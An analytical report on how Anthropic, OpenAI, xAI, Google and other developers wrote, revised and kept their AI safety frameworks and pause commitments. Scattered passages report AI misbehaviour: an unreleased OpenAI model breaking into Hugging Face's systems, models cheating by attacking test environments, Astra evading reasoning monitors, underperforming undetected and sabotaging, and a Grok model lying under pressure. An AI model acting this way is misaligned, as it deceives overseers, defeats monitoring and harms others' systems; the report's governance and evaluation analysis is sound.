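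The most consequential edits concern the definition of automated AI research, on which both the meaning of "highly capable" and the promises to delay depend. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. On Anthropic's older estimate that effective compute grew 35-fold per year, that would mean growth of roughly 1,200-fold (35 × 35) in a year. By version 3.4, models qualified if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic compares that speed with both the speed it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI. In its example, normal progress of 9-fold a year would have to become 81-fold.

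The July amendment addressed the case where AI tools only keep research from slowing down. If progress would have slowed to a third of its usual speed without the tools, and the tools kept it steady, they would have tripled the speed of research. Anthropic would still not consider the threshold crossed, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, not a steady pace. This is a reasonable view of the threshold's purpose, but it also means that AI could be doing most of the work of AI research at Anthropic without triggering any duty to delay. Anthropic revised this definition twice in five months, and each revision changed the point at which the duty begins.

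Version 3.1, of 2 April, responded to some readers who had taken the new policy to mean that Anthropic would pause only in the cases listed in Appendix A. Anthropic explained that it was still "free to take measures such as pausing" whenever it considered them appropriate, and that this had also been true in February. The appendix now adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer in other cases too. Any company is free to pause, with or without a policy, so this addition created no new obligation.

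Anthropic used this freedom on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would delay its next frontier model. The six-week delay is meant to give researchers time to develop new protections, and Amodei may extend it in January if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause applies to general release (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), whereas the 2023 clause also covered training.

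So a developer may hold back a model on its own, even when no rule requires it. But Anthropic chose both the length of this delay and the test for ending it. It may also have given up little by waiting. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news and describes mounting criticism of Anthropic from people who work on AI safety.

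### The argument from collective action

Anthropic defended the 2026 change by pointing to a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back but anyone who holds back alone loses. It argued that the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If the careful ones paused while the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe.

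The company had hoped to avoid this with the help of governments. It expected reaching a threshold to be a clear moment when it could show its evidence and ask others to act. Anthropic says it instead found a "zone of ambiguity". By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Meanwhile, politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards for later levels also looked impossible for one company to build. RAND considers the top level on its security scale "currently not possible", and thinks that reaching it will probably take help from national security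 agencies.

GovAI also reports the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could have forced it to pause. With that penalty gone, the company can describe the danger more honestly. This seems right, but the same argument applies to any halt provision that depends on a developer's own finding. Having someone else make the finding could also fix the problem.

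Critics reply that all this was foreseeable in 2023. They are clearly right about competition, because Anthropic did foresee it. The emergency provision in version 1.0 dealt with a reckless rival, and the footnote on other companies' models was meant to prevent a "race to the bottom". Anthropic also says it knew from the start that it might not be able to meet the later levels alone. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had publicly recommended escape clauses in 2024. Zvi recounts that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky never trusted the policy.

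The politics were harder to predict. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, admitted that the company had misjudged what the environment would be like by 2026, but it was not foolish to forecast serious regulation in the autumn of 2023. The trouble with testing was partly predictable, since version 1.0 had already called the design of such tests "a nascent area of research". The objection is therefore stronger against the original promise than against the decision to withdraw it. If Anthropic knew that it might be unable to pause alone, it should have made the promise conditional in the main text from the start.

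Anthropic may not have needed the argument yet, since it acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the clause and used the footnote if that situation arose. GovAI considered this option and preferred the open change, because a company in that position would be tempted to claim that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. The temptation remains, since Anthropic can still defend a release by comparing itself with its rivals, though it must now set out the comparison in a Risk Report.

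GovAI also thought a lone pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that it might have pushed others to address the collective problem. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release would not have that effect. In comments to TIME that Zvi quotes, Chris Painter of METR worried about "frog-boiling", in which the danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. GovAI added that if regulation is the only real solution, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for it.

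### How close the clause was to stopping Anthropic

In February 2026, the clause was not about to pause any publicly known model. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had placed Claude Opus 4.6 below the entry-level research threshold. Crossing that threshold would not necessarily have caused a pause, because Anthropic already had the security measures required at that point. It would also have had to make a written case about the model's goals, but it had prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

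The clause would have become a serious constraint at the next thresholds, which required ASL-4 safeguards that Anthropic had not built or even finished defining.

It is less certain how far away those thresholds were. Anthropic was already using assessments it called "more subjective than we would like" to rule out even the entry-level research threshold. Karnofsky has written that the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching the ASL-4 thresholds within about two years. He saw no plausible way to be secure against state attackers by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much.

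So the clause was probably a year or two from binding, and Anthropic expected to fail it when it did. The timing looks better than in 2025, when Anthropic made the change on insiders just before a release. But because Anthropic replaced the clause before it applied, nobody will find out whether the company would have stopped.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Much of the anger was about what Anthropic's employees had told people. Zvi collected the exchanges, some from LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write. A critic had complained there that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, recalled more than a dozen times when employees said the policy bound Anthropic to the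 mast, like Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so he could not steer towards the Sirens.

Hubinger maintains that the comment described where the lines were and did not predict that Anthropic would keep them there. Drake Thomas, another employee, agreed that the comment was a poor example, but conceded that the first version of the policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they turned out to be. Thomas called this poor judgement and accepted a share of the blame.

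Thomas also disclosed that staff had been able to follow early discussion of something like version 3 since January 2025. In version 2.2, which took effect that May, Anthropic still introduced the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The early discussion doesn't show that Anthropic had already decided to change the policy, and the board seems to have approved the change only shortly before the announcement. But for about a year, the published policy made a firmer promise than the version people inside the company were debating.

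In Anthropic's defence, it had always reserved the right to amend the policy, it followed the proper procedure, and there is no sign that it ever trained a model in breach of the clause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied that the change was a U-turn. Researchers at GovAI were less troubled than most, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they criticised Anthropic for letting people believe the commitment was binding, and they feared other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without becoming more transparent.

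On balance, Anthropic followed its rule about amendments but broke the promise most people thought it had made. The pause clause was never much of a constraint because the board could delete it, but Anthropic had called it a commitment, advertised it, and told readers to expect incremental changes. Few critics wanted the company to pause merely because it had said it would. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought people should hold the company accountable for breaking its promises.

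Zvi took a similar view and concluded that readers should treat anything Anthropic now calls a commitment as a statement of intent. Zvi has also promised to publicly admit the mistake if Anthropic ever takes an extended pause that significantly hurts the company. A six-week pause while the share price rises probably doesn't qualify.

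## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its four-year alignment goal

Anthropic replaced its pause clause before any model triggered it. OpenAI still had one in August 2026, when it found that a model called Astra might have reached the highest danger level in its safety framework. OpenAI's response is probably the closest thing yet to a real test of a pause clause.

OpenAI published its policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on 18 December 2023 and replaced it with version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025. Version 2 weakened some duties and tightened others, and several of the changes affected what OpenAI later had to do about Astra.

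### What changed in version 2

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high and critical risk, scored with and without safeguards | High and Critical capability |
| Release | Only if the risk with safeguards is medium or lower | High and Critical models need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Further development | Only if the risk with safeguards is high or lower | At Critical, halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level, and then develop only with sufficient safeguards |
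| Tracked risks | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Tests on fine-tuned models | For each kind of misuse | Depends on the access OpenAI expects attackers to have |
| When to test | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it |
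| Rival developers | No provision | Competitor clause |

In the beta, OpenAI scored each risk twice, once without safeguards and once with them. A model that scored high on cybersecurity could still go on sale if safeguards lowered the second score to medium. OpenAI ran the same tests both times, an approach it considered flawed by 2025. A model can fail a test of ability because it refuses to answer, and that failure is weak evidence of what a user who got past the refusals could do.

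Version 2 treats the two questions separately. OpenAI first measures what a model can do when it rarely refuses. It then writes a Safeguards Report on the ways someone could still cause severe harm and how well each safeguard would prevent them. This method is better, but it left the release rule without a fixed threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, now judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. In both versions, the leadership can also decide without the group. OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium levels because they played no operational role, even though medium had been the limit for release.

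Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, thought version 2 was clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the sections on safeguards rarely specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Version 2 raised some thresholds and lowered others. Under the beta, a model was critical for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", or carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. Version 2 kept the second test but reduced the first to "many hardened real-world critical systems", which a model is likely to meet sooner.

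Version 2 raised the threshold for Critical risk in both biology and AI research. A model that enabled anyone to create a known biological threat was Critical in the beta but would only be High in version 2. For AI research, the beta gave the example of a model that could, by itself, find and confirm a way to double computing efficiency. Version 2 requires a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months.

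### Persuasion

The beta framework tracked how well a model could change people's beliefs or get them to act. A model at the high level would be as persuasive as someone able to change opinion across a country. A model at the critical level could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which OpenAI thought would make it a powerful weapon for controlling nations and interfering with democracy.

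Version 2 dropped the persuasion category, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* the day after publication. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as labels showing where content came from. It said it would address the rest through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and its investigations of influence operations. It also said that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria, which cover only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

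This last reason is weak, because OpenAI tracked persuasion under the beta, which defined catastrophic risk in much the same way, with the same financial threshold and the severe harm or death of "many individuals". Zvi replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society could not cope with a model at the beta's critical level, however it responded, and that such a framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems. He accepted that other teams and society could deal with milder persuasion. That distinction seems right, and OpenAI could have stopped worrying about models that write a decent opinion piece while still testing for the dangerous levels.

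OpenAI (2026) has since covered "harmful manipulation" again in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It published this framework on 28 May to explain how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for OpenAI's internal practices, including those that go beyond the law.

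### Fewer fixed tests

Fine-tuning a model on chosen material can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. In the beta framework, OpenAI promised to test model versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place. In version 2, it matches the tests to what attackers could probably do, and lists fine-tuning as an example of what to add to the tests if it plans to release a model's weights.

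This is a reasonable way to estimate the danger from customers who reach a model only through OpenAI's servers, because they cannot retrain it freely. It is a less reasonable way to estimate the danger from thieves, who could fine-tune stolen weights however they liked. OpenAI evidently takes theft seriously, because it requires strict security for every High model. In the change log, OpenAI describes the new rule only as "more detail on our capability elicitation approach", so a reader who checked only the log would not learn that OpenAI had dropped the old promise.

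OpenAI also dropped its rule of retesting whenever effective compute more than doubled. At the 35-fold yearly growth that Anthropic once estimated, that would happen about every ten weeks. OpenAI pointed out that advances in reasoning now let it improve models with less training, which makes compute a poorer guide, but it didn't replace the rule with another fixed trigger. The group now decides whether and when forecasts justify a test during development. This matters for the pause clause because a company that tests mainly before release may find out late that it should have stopped training.

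In the beta, OpenAI also promised safety drills at least once a year and independent audits of its test results. In version 2, it "deprioritized" the drills in favour of continuous testing of its safeguards and replaced the audits with outside evaluations, which it arranges if it thinks a release warrants them and evaluators are available.

### Where version 2 is stricter

The beta barely addressed models that might cause harm without a malicious user. A single sentence required dependable evidence that a model at the critical level would not start catastrophic tasks unless told to. Version 2 applies earlier and also covers significant AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally. Once a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI needs safeguards against misalignment before using it internally on a large scale. Stein-Perlman considered this much better than the old sentence but found the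 suggested safeguards inadequate.

A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking this rule after it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as High in cybersecurity, in February 2026. OpenAI denied this, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Each side can cite the policy's wording, because the requirement has no exception but the explanation printed beside it links the danger to models that can also act on their own for long periods. A violation could have exposed OpenAI to millions of dollars in penalties under California's AI safety law, so vague wording in a voluntary policy can now have legal consequences.

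### The competitor clause

Under the competitor clause in version 2, OpenAI may lower its safeguards for a type of risk if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and that the risk landscape has changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

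The clause is based on marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what already exists. If anyone can get help with a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, blocking the same request on ChatGPT protects fewer people. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the clause as a response to a rival that releases a dangerous system, but the policy also covers a rival that has only developed one.

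The argument works better for misuse than for misalignment, because a second model that escapes control is a new danger even if the first has already escaped. The clause doesn't distinguish between misuse and misalignment. The promise to stay more protective than the rival is also easy to keep if the rival has almost no safeguards. Most of the restraint therefore has to come from the condition on overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself. Still, the clause changes how strong OpenAI's safeguards must be while requiring it to have some, whereas Anthropic's 2026 policy makes the duty to delay depend on rivals.

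Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI invoking the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A rival's dangerous model could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient, and the four conditions, including the public acknowledgement, would not apply.

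OpenAI did not invoke it in its public announcements about Astra.

### Astra and the Critical level

Version 2 was in force when the question of Astra came up. It required OpenAI to "halt further development" of any model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until the company had specified safeguards and security standards for that level. OpenAI had not specified them in April 2025. The framework has a long appendix on safeguards for High models but no equivalent for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. The framework also required extra safeguards during the development of any model that had reached that level or that OpenAI forecast would reach it.

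On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of tests, it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

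Part of the slowdown had a different cause. Shortly before, during a cybersecurity test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company then stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Version 2 did not require a training pause after an accident, so OpenAI chose to make this stop, the broadest of the summer, outside its pause clause.

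By 18 August, some training and testing of Astra met the new security standard and was going ahead, but a significant number of other workloads were still waiting. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra Critical, the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. At first, OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and it planned to widen access for defenders later.

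OpenAI says it delayed parts of both development and release. There is no reason to doubt this, but outsiders cannot tell how long OpenAI delayed the release because the company had not published a planned release date.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

OpenAI never halted all development of Astra. Whether it should have depends on when the duty to halt began and what counts as specifying a safeguard.

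On the reading most favourable to OpenAI, the duty to halt began only when a model was found to be Critical. That happened on 1 September, and the announcement that day included a section on the safeguards such models require, so OpenAI had already specified its safeguards and did not have to halt. Before that date, Astra was at most forecast to reach the Critical level. It needed extra safeguards during development, and OpenAI paused the work that lacked them.

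On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped all further development in August until it had written a standard for Critical models. A rating describes a capability the model already has, so if Astra was Critical on 1 September, it probably was on 7 August too, when OpenAI was still introducing the controls. The rule was also meant to apply to a standard in the framework, like the one for High models, and on this reading a list of measures in a blog post is a poor substitute.

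The favourable reading fits the words slightly better, because version 2 requires only that OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and does not say where. But under that reading the rule has a weakness, because a company can shorten a halt by writing down its safeguards quickly, or avoid one altogether by writing them before it makes its rating official. Nothing suggests that OpenAI held back the rating for this reason. It published its suspicion within a day of reaching it, when waiting would have been easier.

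The beta's written requirements would have been harder to satisfy. One of its worked examples closely resembles what happened in 2026. In the example, OpenAI's team forecasts that a model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months, once training ends. The company then stops training until safeguards would keep the risk at high or below, and an outside audit confirms this before work continues, if qualified auditors exist. The 2026 warning, however, came from a few days of tests on a model already in development, and OpenAI did not have six months to prepare.

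### How good the safeguards were

Version 2 allowed the release only if the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, and OpenAI published evidence that they had improved. When OpenAI tested the models with requests designed to get around the rules on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

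Monitoring is a weaker point. OpenAI relied on monitors as its second line of defence, and they read the reasoning the model writes out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without detection, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. These were artificial conditions, and OpenAI found Astra better behaved than Sol overall.

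Six days after the release, OpenAI amended its detailed safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to caution that the absence of observed failures did not prove the model reliable in every setting. The review *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* found several of the original claims unjustified and argued that some of the apparently better behaviour might be a warning sign. It also noted that a successor, version 6.1, already existed. When new versions arrive this quickly, a standard that takes months to write could easily be out of date by the time it is published.

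OpenAI did not update the framework in time. On 18 August it said that it needed to go beyond its current approach, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. The announcement of 1 September still linked to the April 2025 version, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor since. OpenAI had only "expected" to revise the framework before a model became Critical, so this was a missed preparatory deadline more than a broken promise. Even so, OpenAI had to work out what the Critical level required after it already had a model that might have reached it.

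### The Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within the decade. The team was led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. They acknowledged that success was not guaranteed.

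OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. Because the pledge was based on the July 2023 amount, its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company acquired more. If the total had tripled every year, the share would have fallen to about 7 percent after one year and 2 percent after two. The announcement gave no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could provide little of the promised computing power for three years and still claim that it would catch up in the fourth.

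The team published its best-known result that December, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Humans may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are, so the researchers studied a similar problem by using a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With extra techniques, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, better than the weaker model but below its own full ability. The beta framework, published the same week, named Superalignment among the teams that would recommend safeguards and help assess new models.

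Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than eleven months after announcing it. The company moved the remaining members into other research groups and put John Schulman, another co-founder, in charge of alignment work. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

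Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported a few days later that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. His sources, about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips and that it had never been clear how the company would calculate the 20 percent. OpenAI has not published figures that would settle the matter. The evidence against the company is therefore testimony, much of it anonymous, though Leike's public complaint supports the anonymous accounts and he was in a position to know.

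OpenAI seems to have missed its computing pledge, since it was apparently far behind when it closed the team that was supposed to use the computing power. The four-year goal is not due until July 2027, and OpenAI still does alignment research. But it closed the team responsible for the goal and named no successor with the same deadline, so in practice the deadline seems to have lapsed without an announcement. In August 2026, with eleven months left, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described its unreleased models as showing "various degrees of misalignment".

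## The February 2025 deadline for company safety frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks on their own schedules. On 21 May 2024, at the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The agreement was voluntary and carried no penalty for missing the deadline.

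### What the companies promised

Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks". The framework would set thresholds at which those risks became intolerable unless reduced, and explain how the company would stay below them and what it would do if a model reached them. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

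Companies from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East accepted this halt provision, which made no exception for a company whose rivals did not halt. But each company would choose its own thresholds, and the agreement assigned nobody to check whether a model had crossed them. A company could also change its approach if it published its reasons.

Some of the other duties had no deadline. The companies agreed to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments, unless this increased risk or gave away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments took part in assessing their models.

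Four more companies signed on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

### Who published, and when

| | Original sixteen | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published before 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver | Magic |
| Published in the week before the summit | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft | |
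| Published around the summit or by the end of March | Amazon, xAI (draft) | Nvidia |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published nothing by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |

The table follows METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of what the signatories have published. A copy of the list in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* dates Meta's framework to 3 February and Microsoft's to 8 February. METR's own list, which appears to be in order of publication, places G42 and Cohere between Meta and Microsoft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) dates Naver's framework to 2024 and Amazon's to 2025.

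Eight of the original sixteen companies probably published a finished framework in time, and xAI published a draft. The deadline seems to have affected the companies that published in the last week, but it required much less of those that already had a framework. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, dated 7 February, pointed to the company's December 2023 framework and said a revised version would follow later in the year.

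Companies stopped publishing frameworks almost immediately after the summit. METR counted twelve in March 2025 and the same twelve in December, ten months after the deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories as having broken the promise, including all three Chinese companies. MiniMax and 01.AI had signed only three days before the deadline, and neither had kept the promise by the end of the year.

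The number probably still stands at twelve of twenty in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine large developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had no published framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that Z.ai had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk. There is no sign of a framework from the other four.

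Some of the eight companies might answer that the commitments cover only "frontier" models, meaning ones that match or exceed the most advanced. That could excuse a company from testing a less capable model for catastrophic risks. It is a poor excuse for not publishing a safety framework, because the company's promise to publish one did not depend on how capable its next model was.

### How METR and the Midas Project decide what counts

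METR counts companies that have published a policy for evaluating and managing severe AI risks. It leaves out IBM, which summarized its existing governance practices, and separately lists Samsung's framework for on-device AI. Its count is otherwise fairly inclusive. In March 2025 it included xAI's framework, which it marked as a draft. It also includes Cohere's, which covers issues such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs. METR says that listing a document is not an endorsement.

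The Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, graded each company on whether it had delivered every component of the Seoul promise. The Midas Project (2025) announced on 19 February that ten of the original sixteen companies had fallen short, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group found the risk thresholds vague across all the companies.

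The two methods treat Meta differently. It published a framework a week early, so METR lists it, but the Midas Project listed it among the companies that fell short. Both counts are valid. METR's is easier to reproduce, while the Midas Project's is closer to what the companies promised but relies more on the grader's opinion.

METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, updated in December 2025, gives a middle figure. Nine frameworks had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Some had only one kind of halting condition. Amazon and xAI, for example, covered only deployment, and Nvidia covered only development. Cohere had neither. Only six companies had capability thresholds and both kinds of halting condition: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

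By this measure, six of the twenty signatories had written down the main thing they promised in Seoul. The measure is slightly too strict, because the Seoul text also allowed thresholds based on something other than capabilities, such as estimates of risk.

### xAI's missed date

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the February deadline with an eight-page draft. It set out the company's approach to safety, the benchmarks it would use and what it would consider before deploying a model. It applied only to future models "not currently in development", as 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* pointed out, so xAI could release whatever it was already building without breaking it.

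xAI gave itself three months to finish the policy. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, gives the date as 10 May 2025. It passed without a final version, and the Midas Project noticed. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, brought the lapse to wider attention three days later.

In July, with the policy still unfinished, xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at its rival Anthropic, called this "reckless".

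The full version that xAI (2025) published is dated 20 August 2025, 102 days after the company's own deadline and a little over six months after the one set in Seoul. It was more serious than the draft and, unlike most frameworks, included a limit that an outsider could check. xAI would not deploy a model that lied in more than half of the cases on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers when it is asked neutrally with its answers under pressure to lie.

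xAI's limit allowed a model to lie under pressure 49 percent of the time. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which failed with a score of 71.9 percent, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account based on the Midas Project's monitoring. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replied that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit.

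On 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) replaced the policy with one written to comply with California's SB 53, which was about to take effect. The new policy kept the MASK limit, with no exception for coding models, and required models to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI had missed its own deadline by more than three months but had a document ready in time for the legal one. The comparison is limited because it is a single case and most of the writing was already done by December.

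xAI dropped the numerical limits in the version of its framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, which draws heavily on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (xAI, 2026). The company instead promises to go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This promise is broader than the earlier one because it covers development as well as deployment, but it is also much harder to break, since nobody outside xAI can tell what risks the company would find unacceptable.

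### Google's timetable and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report

Google published its first Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. It described capability thresholds and tests that would warn the company when a model was getting close to one. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) said that Google aimed to have the framework "fully implemented by early 2025", which Google DeepMind expected to be well before the risks became real.

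It would have been hard for Google to miss this deadline, because "early 2025" has no clear end and Google did not define full implementation. The critique *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* pointed out that Google often used the word "aim" but never "commit", and had not yet tied its safeguards to test results.

Google released version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that the new version included new techniques for dealing with models that might deceive people. In the same document, Google warned that it might not adopt the measures unless other developers adopted similar ones, a condition that is not in the Seoul text.

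Google had published its framework on time. Outsiders got their first good chance to see it in use on 25 March, when the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat its rivals by "meaningful margins". Google published no information about safety tests with the model. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental" and that a report would come with the production launch. By then, as TIME later reported, Google had already given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

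On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a short model card, a document describing a model and its tests. It published the details of its tests for dangerous capabilities on 28 April, in a 17-page document. Google had found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking.

If a report is due when a company deploys a model, the company can postpone the report for as long as it calls the release an experiment.

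On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK (2025) organised their open letter, which relied on the promise to explain how outsiders take part in assessing models. As Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported, they wanted Google to:

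- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish safety reports on a set timeline; 
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates of the tests.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google then told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, only after releasing the model.

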